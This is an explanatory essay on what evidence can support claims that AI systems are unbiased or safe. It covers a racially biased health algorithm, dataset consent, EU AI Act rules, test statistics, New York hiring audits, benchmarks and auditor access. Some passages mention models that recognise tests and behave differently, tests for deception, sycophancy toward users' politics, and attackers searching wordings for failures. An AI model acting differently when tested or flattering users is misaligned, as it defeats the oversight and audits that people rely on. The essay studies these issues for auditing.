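Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically identified the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as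 the patients' later health records.

The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm was designed to predict their total medical cost, which it did about equally well for both races. At the median score, black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

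The reason is that black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care, for example if they lack transport or childcare. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by them may also contribute. In a randomised trial the paper cites, black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was black.

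The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

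| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of black patients. A developer comparing the three models' overall accuracy might still have thought the choice unimportant, because all three found patients with high costs and many illnesses.

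Doctors did little to correct the scores. Among the patients actually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. According to the paper's statistical test, chance could easily explain the difference.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its national data. At equal risk scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The inputs and training process stayed the same, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, although some remained.

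### Why the data's distribution could not expose the fault

Someone checking the hospital's data in the usual ways might have counted the patients of each race, looked for missing values and confirmed that the recorded costs were correct. None of this would have revealed the problem, which was the assumption that costs measured need.

No statistic computed from the insurance records alone could have shown whether cost was a reasonable measure of need. Two hypothetical hospitals could have identical records in which black patients cost less than white patients with the same diagnoses. At the first hospital, the black patients have milder illnesses, while at the second they are equally ill but receive less treatment. Cost is a reasonable measure of need only at the first, but any test that uses only the insurance records must give the same result for both. Kusner and Loftus point out that different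 causal explanations can produce the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests and other clinical measurements, which an insurer's payment records don't contain.

Software can help compare alternative targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool that compared the same three targets using the records of only 1,024 patients. Its developers report that samples this small are enough to find the least biased target. But somebody must first suspect that the original target is biased and collect another measure to compare it with.

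### Matching the evidence to the meaning

| What "unbiased" means | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Representative of a named population | Counts of each group, compared with a census or other reference figures |
| Equally accurate labels | Repeated labelling by independent people, with agreement measured for each group |
| A target that measures what matters | Comparison of the target with an independent measure, for each group |
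| No record of past injustice | Records of where the data came from, how people were chosen and what they consented to |

Agreement between labellers has to be broken down by group because a high average can hide low agreement on one group. Suppose two people label 1,000 examples and agree on 90 per cent. If 900 examples come from one group and 100 from another, they could agree on 94 per cent of the first group and only 54 per cent of the second. Even high agreement is limited evidence that the labels are unbiased, since labellers who share a prejudice will make the same mistakes.

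Evidence about past injustice is the least conclusive. Records can show that a bank's data came from branches that once refused black customers, but a lack of such records doesn't show that its branches treated everyone fairly. Consent is a separate matter, because the promotions in the earlier example would be no fairer if every employee had agreed to the use of their records.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators use it to answer standard questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, and which uses they advise against. A datasheet is the creators' own account, so it isn't proof of what they say. It is still useful, because "we recruited volunteers in 12 cities and paid each of them" is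 much easier to check than "our data are unbiased".

### What FHIBE cost and what it left out

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a set of photographs for testing whether image software works equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares it with 27 earlier datasets. Most came from the web, and only four mention the consent of the people shown. FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. These adults signed consent forms, reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw their images at any time and keep their payment.

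Sony bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That is about $74 for each published image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Even at the purchase price of $10.75 an image, a training set of a billion images would cost more than $10 billion. The method is therefore affordable for a test set but not for the much larger sets that companies use to train large image models.

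Many of the rejected images had problems with consent. Sony excluded 5,855 because of faulty consent or copyright forms and 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not have been the person shown. Xiang and colleagues suspect that higher pay for people who were hard to recruit also attracted fraud. The suspicious images more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them made the dataset less balanced. Staff searched online for 400 of the remaining people, and found and removed 14. This suggests that about 3.5 per cent of the people they didn't search for would raise the same doubt.

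FHIBE is not representative of the world's population. About 45 per cent of its images come from Africa, which has less than a fifth of the world's people, and 4 per cent from Europe. That is reasonable for a test set, which needs enough images of each group to measure how often a model fails on it. But FHIBE excludes children and anyone who failed a short English test. Dividing its images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together also gives 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer.

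Xiang and colleagues report that agreement on the dataset's labels was above 90 per cent for body outlines and positions, but only 70 per cent between suppliers for attributes such as hair type. These are overall figures, so they don't establish that the labels are equally accurate for every group.

Two good test sets can also give opposite results. On FHIBE, software that detects people was more accurate for those with darker skin, while on the FACET dataset it was more accurate for those with lighter skin. FHIBE's detailed labels helped to explain this. For one detector, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant in images that showed most of the body. A company that tested its software on only one of these datasets could have published a claim about skin tone that depended largely on how people were standing.

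### Proving which data went into a model

A well-documented dataset is not evidence about a model unless the developer trained the model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

One of Choi and colleagues' methods concerns the random seed, a number from which the software generates its random choices during training. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the seed in advance, and so can't change it later to fit a false account. Another method relies on models temporarily overfitting, which means they do unusually well on examples they have just trained on. If the developer claims to have used certain examples at a certain stage, a verifier can check whether a copy of the model saved at that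 stage does unusually well on them. In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the attacks known from earlier research on proving that training took place.

These checks need the developer's cooperation. An author who suspects that a company trained on a book without permission usually has only the finished model, and may turn to membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether an example was in its training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that such attacks often flag examples that merely resemble the training data. They imagine an auditor using an attack in court to show that a company trained on sensitive records, which the company could discredit by showing how often the attack wrongly flags similar records.

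*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. An accuser has to show that the attack would rarely flag the book if the model had not trained on it. Measuring this false positive rate would require training models on the same data without the book, but the accuser doesn't know the rest of the data and can't afford to retrain a large model. Tramèr and colleagues could measure the rate in their privacy audit only because their models were small enough to retrain many times.

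Zhang and colleagues offer three sound alternatives. The first is to plant a canary, a piece of text that can be recognised later. For example, an author might choose a number at random from a million possibilities and hide it in a web page. If the model later ranks that number as the most likely of the million, the author has strong evidence that the model was trained on the page, because a model that wasn't trained on it would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The second, watermarking the data, works on a similar principle. The third is to get the model to reproduce a long passage of the original. Canaries and watermarks help only those who planted them before training, and a reproduced passage may have come from a copy on another site.

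Proving what data a model learned from does not show that the data are good. The health algorithm would still have underestimated the needs of black patients even with a flawless proof that it had learned from millions of genuine insurance claims.

### What Article 10 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 10 covers the data for these systems but does not require it to be unbiased. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, datasets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as error-free and complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. Developers must examine them for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent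 compliance.

A less noticed duty is directly relevant to the choice of target. Under the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, developers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". If a developer wrote "we assume that cost measures need", an auditor could challenge that specific assumption. But the duty is only to state the assumption, so a careless developer could do that without testing it.

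Article 10 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

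The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the Commission requested a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to help developers meet the data rules. DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026 under the title *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). A second standard, described in DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, is meant to define ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. To save time, the standards bodies may publish key drafts without a final formal vote if the public enquiry vote is positive, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

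According to its summary, the bias standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording gives companies considerable influence over what counts as bias. If a company specified that its software should predict cost, a check against that specification alone could miss the problem with the health algorithm.

### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

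The health algorithm didn't use race, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' race to discover that it was biased. Most evidence about bias in datasets also requires this kind of information, because nobody can count groups or compare their labels without knowing who belongs to which group. European law treats ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, which companies may use only in limited circumstances.

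Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking people to describe themselves, but publishing their answers may also expose them. Sony asked FHIBE's participants about disability and pregnancy but released only totals, so researchers can't use the answers to test whether software fails more often for disabled people.

Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, permits some of this testing and, unlike Article 10, already applies. Developers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, prevent reuse and record why they needed the data. The article gives the same permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to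 test.

These conditions are hard to turn into rules an engineer can follow. Davenport, who leads the group writing the data standards, asked in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025) how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary". A developer can't easily know whether synthetic data would reveal a bias without first comparing them with the real data.

Article 4a also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The developer may not give other parties access to the sensitive data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Read literally, these rules prevent an independent auditor from repeating the test on the same data, and after the deletion the developer can't repeat it either. An auditor who wants more than the developer's word may therefore have to watch the developer run the test and see only the totals for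 each group.

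## What statistical tests and field studies can show

A developer tests a system on some cases and then makes a claim about all the cases it will handle. Statistics can show how far the test result is likely to differ from the true rate by chance, but only if the test cases are a random sample of those the claim covers, and often they aren't.

### A test without failures

Suppose a company asks its medical chatbot 1,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. The chatbot may still give dangerous answers at some rate p. If the n questions in a test are independent, the probability of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is only 5 per cent:

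(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 answers with no dangerous ones, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If the chatbot answers a million questions a day, that result is compatible with up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous answer in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

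The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the company wrote 50 questions and reworded each one 20 times, the 1,000 answers may provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials, for which the bound is 6 per cent. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The most serious problem arises when deployment differs from the test. Suppose 2 per cent of real users ask about medicines for young children, and the test contains no such questions. All the answers to those questions could be dangerous without affecting the test result, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.3 + 2, or about 2.3 per cent. A million more questions of the original kinds could not bring the bound below 2 per cent. The company has to collect questions of the missing kind, but it may not know which kinds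 are missing until people start using the chatbot.

Some users also search for failures. An attacker may try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that works, so a failure rate measured on random questions doesn't predict how often the attacker will succeed. Some models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. When a claim rests on an evaluation of an AI agent, Zhao asks the evaluator to name the exact version tested, compare the result with a trivial baseline and make the test repeatable. Zhao says that even then, the evaluation can't establish that the result will carry over to a new deployment.

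### The uncertainty in an impact ratio

Chance also affects comparisons between groups. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 48 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 30 and 24 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80.

Another 400 applicants from the same population would probably give a different ratio. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

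√(1/48 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.166

Multiplying and dividing 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.166) gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.58 to 1.11. The data are compatible with a tool that selects the second group at little more than half the rate of the first, and with one that slightly favours the second group.

With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.72 and 0.89. It no longer includes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But it still includes values on both sides of 0.80, which American employers have long treated as a threshold.

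### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, also called the 80 per cent rule, an impact ratio below 0.80 only begins a legal inquiry. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, describes it as a rule of thumb and notes that a ratio above 0.80 isn't conclusive either.

In the example with 400 applicants, the tool just passes. If it had selected 47 people from the second group instead of 48, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. A developer who wants to show that the true ratio is above 0.80 needs far more data. If the measured ratio were 0.85 and the first group's selection rate were still 30 per cent, the developer would need about 5,500 applicants in each group to raise the lower end of the interval above 0.80.

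A tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still treat people unequally. If it advances 96 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, but the tool rejects members of the second group five times as often. Like demographic parity, the ratio does not measure whether the tool picks the right people.

The rule's legal status is also changing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the main federal law against job discrimination. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. An employer afraid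 of a low ratio might pick candidates by race to raise it, which is a reason not to make the ratio a target. But that risk doesn't make the ratio a less accurate description of who was selected.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Employers would still have a reason to calculate the ratio, because withdrawing the guidelines does not remove their liability for neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026).

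### New York City's experiment with compulsory audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, becoming the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published results show a large disparity between groups.

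The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had published both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

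The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

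The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But employers who decide whether they are covered can also, in effect, decide whether to publish a bad result. Suppose half of 1,000 tools have a ratio below 0.80, and employers publish one in ten of the good results but only one in 200 of the bad ones. Readers would see about 50 good results and two or three bad ones. *Null Compliance* found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic categories, though the researchers could not establish why.

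Auditors also omitted 20 per cent of the ratios because the groups concerned each made up less than 2 per cent of the data. They are allowed to do this because estimates for small groups are unreliable. Many of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups. The omissions are statistically defensible, but a reader who sees no low ratio for a group may not realise that its ratio was left out.

The rules also let employers pool their data if they use the same vendor's tool. Imagine two employers, each with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The first employer selects half of each group. The second selects 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, a ratio of 0.50. Together they select 35 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other, so the pooled ratio is 0.86 and both employers can publish a passing result.

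*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't even specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The difference matters because recruiters, like judges who receive risk scores, may overrule the tool more often for one group than for another.

Later work has made more audits available for study. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 public audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and report extensive difficulty finding them.

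The city's own checks did not make up for employers' silence. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had identified one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

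Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how automated employment tools affect employees. That research is needed because, as *Null Compliance* argues, the published audits can't show whether discrimination has fallen or risen under Local Law 144.

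### Different studies answer different questions

An impact ratio describes the results of past decisions. It takes other kinds of evidence to show what caused those results, or whether people would have been better off without the tool.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | How well does the system do on a fixed set of tasks? | Whether the tasks resemble its actual work |
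| Paired-application experiment | Does changing a name or another detail change the decision? | Whether the remaining details put a group at a disadvantage |
| Randomised trial | Does using the system change what happens to people? | Whether the effect would be the same elsewhere |
| Monitoring after release | How is the system doing with its actual users? | What would have happened without it |
| Interviews with affected people | What have people experienced that nobody measured? | How common those experiences are |

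### Benchmark scores

Developers of language models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

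Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model answers 82 per cent of 500 questions correctly and another answers 80 per cent of a separate 500, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so either model could be the better one. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can narrow the interval, but a reader can't do this with only the two scores.

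Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

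Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on the exam does not predict how it will do with larger numbers. Another example is GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because their training data had included some of the GSM8K problems. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more doubtful about it as a test of logical reasoning.

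The percentages in the review are approximate. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Still, the gaps are too large for disagreement between reviewers to explain. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

A score of 95 per cent on a safety benchmark therefore supports only the claim that the model gave acceptable answers to 95 per cent of these questions under this scoring method. To conclude that the model is safe for teenagers, a developer has to define "safe", explain how the questions represent what teenagers ask, and compare the scores with evidence from actual use. Bean and colleagues also recommend checking whether test questions appeared in the training data and examining the wrong answers, which may be trivial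 or may all be about suicide.

### Paired applications

A paired-application experiment tests whether a particular detail affects a decision. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each CV a name common among either white or black Americans. Employers responded to 9.7 per cent of the CVs with white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent of those with black-sounding names. Because the names were random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

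*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that laws often leave the meaning of an AI "audit" vague. An experiment of this kind is one way to make the term precise. Suppose an auditor gives a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. In 940 pairs, the tool makes the same decision for both applications. In 45 it advances only the applicant with the white-sounding name, and in 15 only the other applicant. If the names had no systematic effect, the 60 differing pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 such tests.

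This evidence can conflict with an impact ratio. A tool that marked down black applicants might still select both groups at the same rate if the black applicants were better qualified on average. Conversely, the decision tree that FairSquare proved unfair to women would pass a paired test because it ignored sex. A paired test holds everything else constant, including education and experience, which may differ between groups because of earlier discrimination.

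An auditor who tests hiring software directly also doesn't see how recruiters act on its recommendations. Sending fictitious applications to real employers covers the whole process, but it wastes the employers' time and usually reveals only whether they reply.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

A randomised trial can show whether using an AI system changes what happens to people. One of the strongest recent examples is Sweden's MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, whose main results were published in 2025 and 2026. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists examined each woman's X-rays, or screening with AI. In the AI group, a system first scored the X-rays from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists then examined those with a score of 10, and one examined the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for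 the radiologists.

| | With AI | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI procedure found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened (95 per cent confidence interval about 9 to 51 per cent), and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The share of screened women who were recalled for tests but did not have cancer was similar, at 1.5 per cent with AI and 1.4 per cent without.

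Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial is good evidence that the AI procedure, which needed far fewer readings, was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that the procedure was better.

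Random assignment makes other explanations for the differences unlikely, which is why the trial is much stronger evidence than a high score on stored X-rays. But the trial tested a whole procedure, including experienced radiologists and a rule for when a second one should look at the X-rays. A hospital that used the same software without the radiologists could not rely on the result. The researchers also did not record ethnicity, so a developer could not cite the trial as proof that the system works equally well for every ethnic group.

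### Monitoring after release

Trials take years, and a developer may have replaced the system by the time the results appear. Monitoring can detect problems in the current version as its actual users work with it. A hospital could track how many cancers its radiologists find each month and investigate if the number drops after a software update.

The cause of a change is harder to identify. If the hospital also began screening older women that month, it might find more cancers even though the software had become worse. Random assignment solves this problem, and a hospital can sometimes approximate it by introducing an update in randomly chosen clinics first.

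Hiring tools are also hard to test because an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. If a tool rejects excellent candidates, the employer has no record of the mistake, and the people it did hire may perform very well. The employer could learn more by advancing a few randomly chosen candidates whom the tool would reject. It would have to accept some weaker hires, and it would need enough candidates from each group for a useful comparison.

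### What interviews add

People affected by a system may notice harms that no benchmark or log was designed to record. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent bias audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection. It samples everyday activities instead, and examines whether the cases with the largest disparities are also the ones people think most important. Auditors who rank problems only by their impact ratios assume that they are.

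Interviews can also explain numbers. The students in *Null Compliance* described their searches as time-consuming and frustrating, and on average they looked through 17 to 19 web pages, often without finding what they wanted. This is direct evidence against the law's assumption that job seekers will read the audits and use them to decide where to apply. None of the reports the students found explained enough to help someone make that decision.

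The people interviewed are rarely a random sample, so their accounts can't establish how common a problem is, but they can show that a reassuring statistic has another explanation. People in the auditing industry told interviewers that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. These accounts are a strong reason not to treat the 377 published ratios of 0.80 or higher as typical of the tools in use.

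## Who controls the evidence an auditor sees

A company that pays for an audit and then declines to publish it has decided which evidence the public sees. A company may also choose the test, supply the data or keep the only record of what happened. In each case, a good result is less convincing than it would be if the auditor had controlled the evidence.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 1 per cent of questions. It has a 37 per cent chance of answering 100 random questions without giving a dangerous answer. A chatbot that never gives dangerous answers would always pass this test, so a clean result is about 2.7 times as likely from the safe chatbot as from the dangerous one. But if the company runs five such tests and shows the auditor only the best result, the dangerous chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of producing a clean one. The safe chatbot is then only 1.1 times as likely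 to produce one, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a clean result.

A company that supplies the data can skew an audit by picking cases its system handles well, and one that keeps the only record can leave out a failure. It may do either by accident, and an auditor who sees only the result can't tell.

### Four kinds of access

How much an auditor can check depends on what the company lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

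| Access | What the auditor can do | Examples of claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | The system fails on a certain input, or its failure rate on a random sample is probably below some limit |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | A particular answer is very unlikely, even if it never appeared in a sample |
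| White-box | Also examine the weights and internal calculations, and train the model further | A dangerous skill does not return after a certain amount of further training |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, training data and internal test results, and question staff | The developer trained the model as it says it did and acted on its own warnings |

White-box access includes the two kinds above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could have a company's documents without being able to query its model.

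Black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the model's abilities. Grey-box access, such as access to token probabilities, helps with rare outputs. If a model gives a certain answer once in 100,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the auditor can calculate the chance of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, although other wordings need their own calculations.

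White-box access lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently, because they can calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely. It can also strengthen a claim that a model lacks some tendency. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But the classifier may simply be too weak to detect the information, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

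Some claims can't be checked from the model. An auditor can't verify a privacy guarantee from a model's weights and needs the training code. The fault in the health algorithm lay in the choice of target, so an auditor would need the design documents to check for it. Internal test results also help an auditor concentrate on what the company hasn't tested.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run white-box analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on site. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Employees who leave for a competitor may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, who can be bound by law and contract.

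### What has changed since 2024

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks and produces concrete evidence about a particular system. These are good reasons to require it. But the paper also describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which is no longer a safe assumption when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

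Outsiders still often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). But under a recent agreement, staff of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, assessing its tests for deception and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, 2026). They will see the models' unedited reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

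OpenAI still controls much of the evidence. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers will be able to see which conclusions lack the refused evidence, but not what that evidence contained.

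### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor with extensive access may still be looking at altered records, or using software with the same blind spots as the system under audit. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a protocol for audits of AI agents, including audits in which another agent does some of the checking. The protocol gives each audit three separate grades from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor and the audited agent share, and how hard the evidence is to falsify.

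| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model version, tools, safety filters and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, filters or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most the same cloud service, with a different model family, supplier and tools |
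| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | No learned component, and the auditor has an independent source of data |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved good opinion only has to exploit one weakness. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 overall if it runs the company's own model on the agent's own account of its actions.

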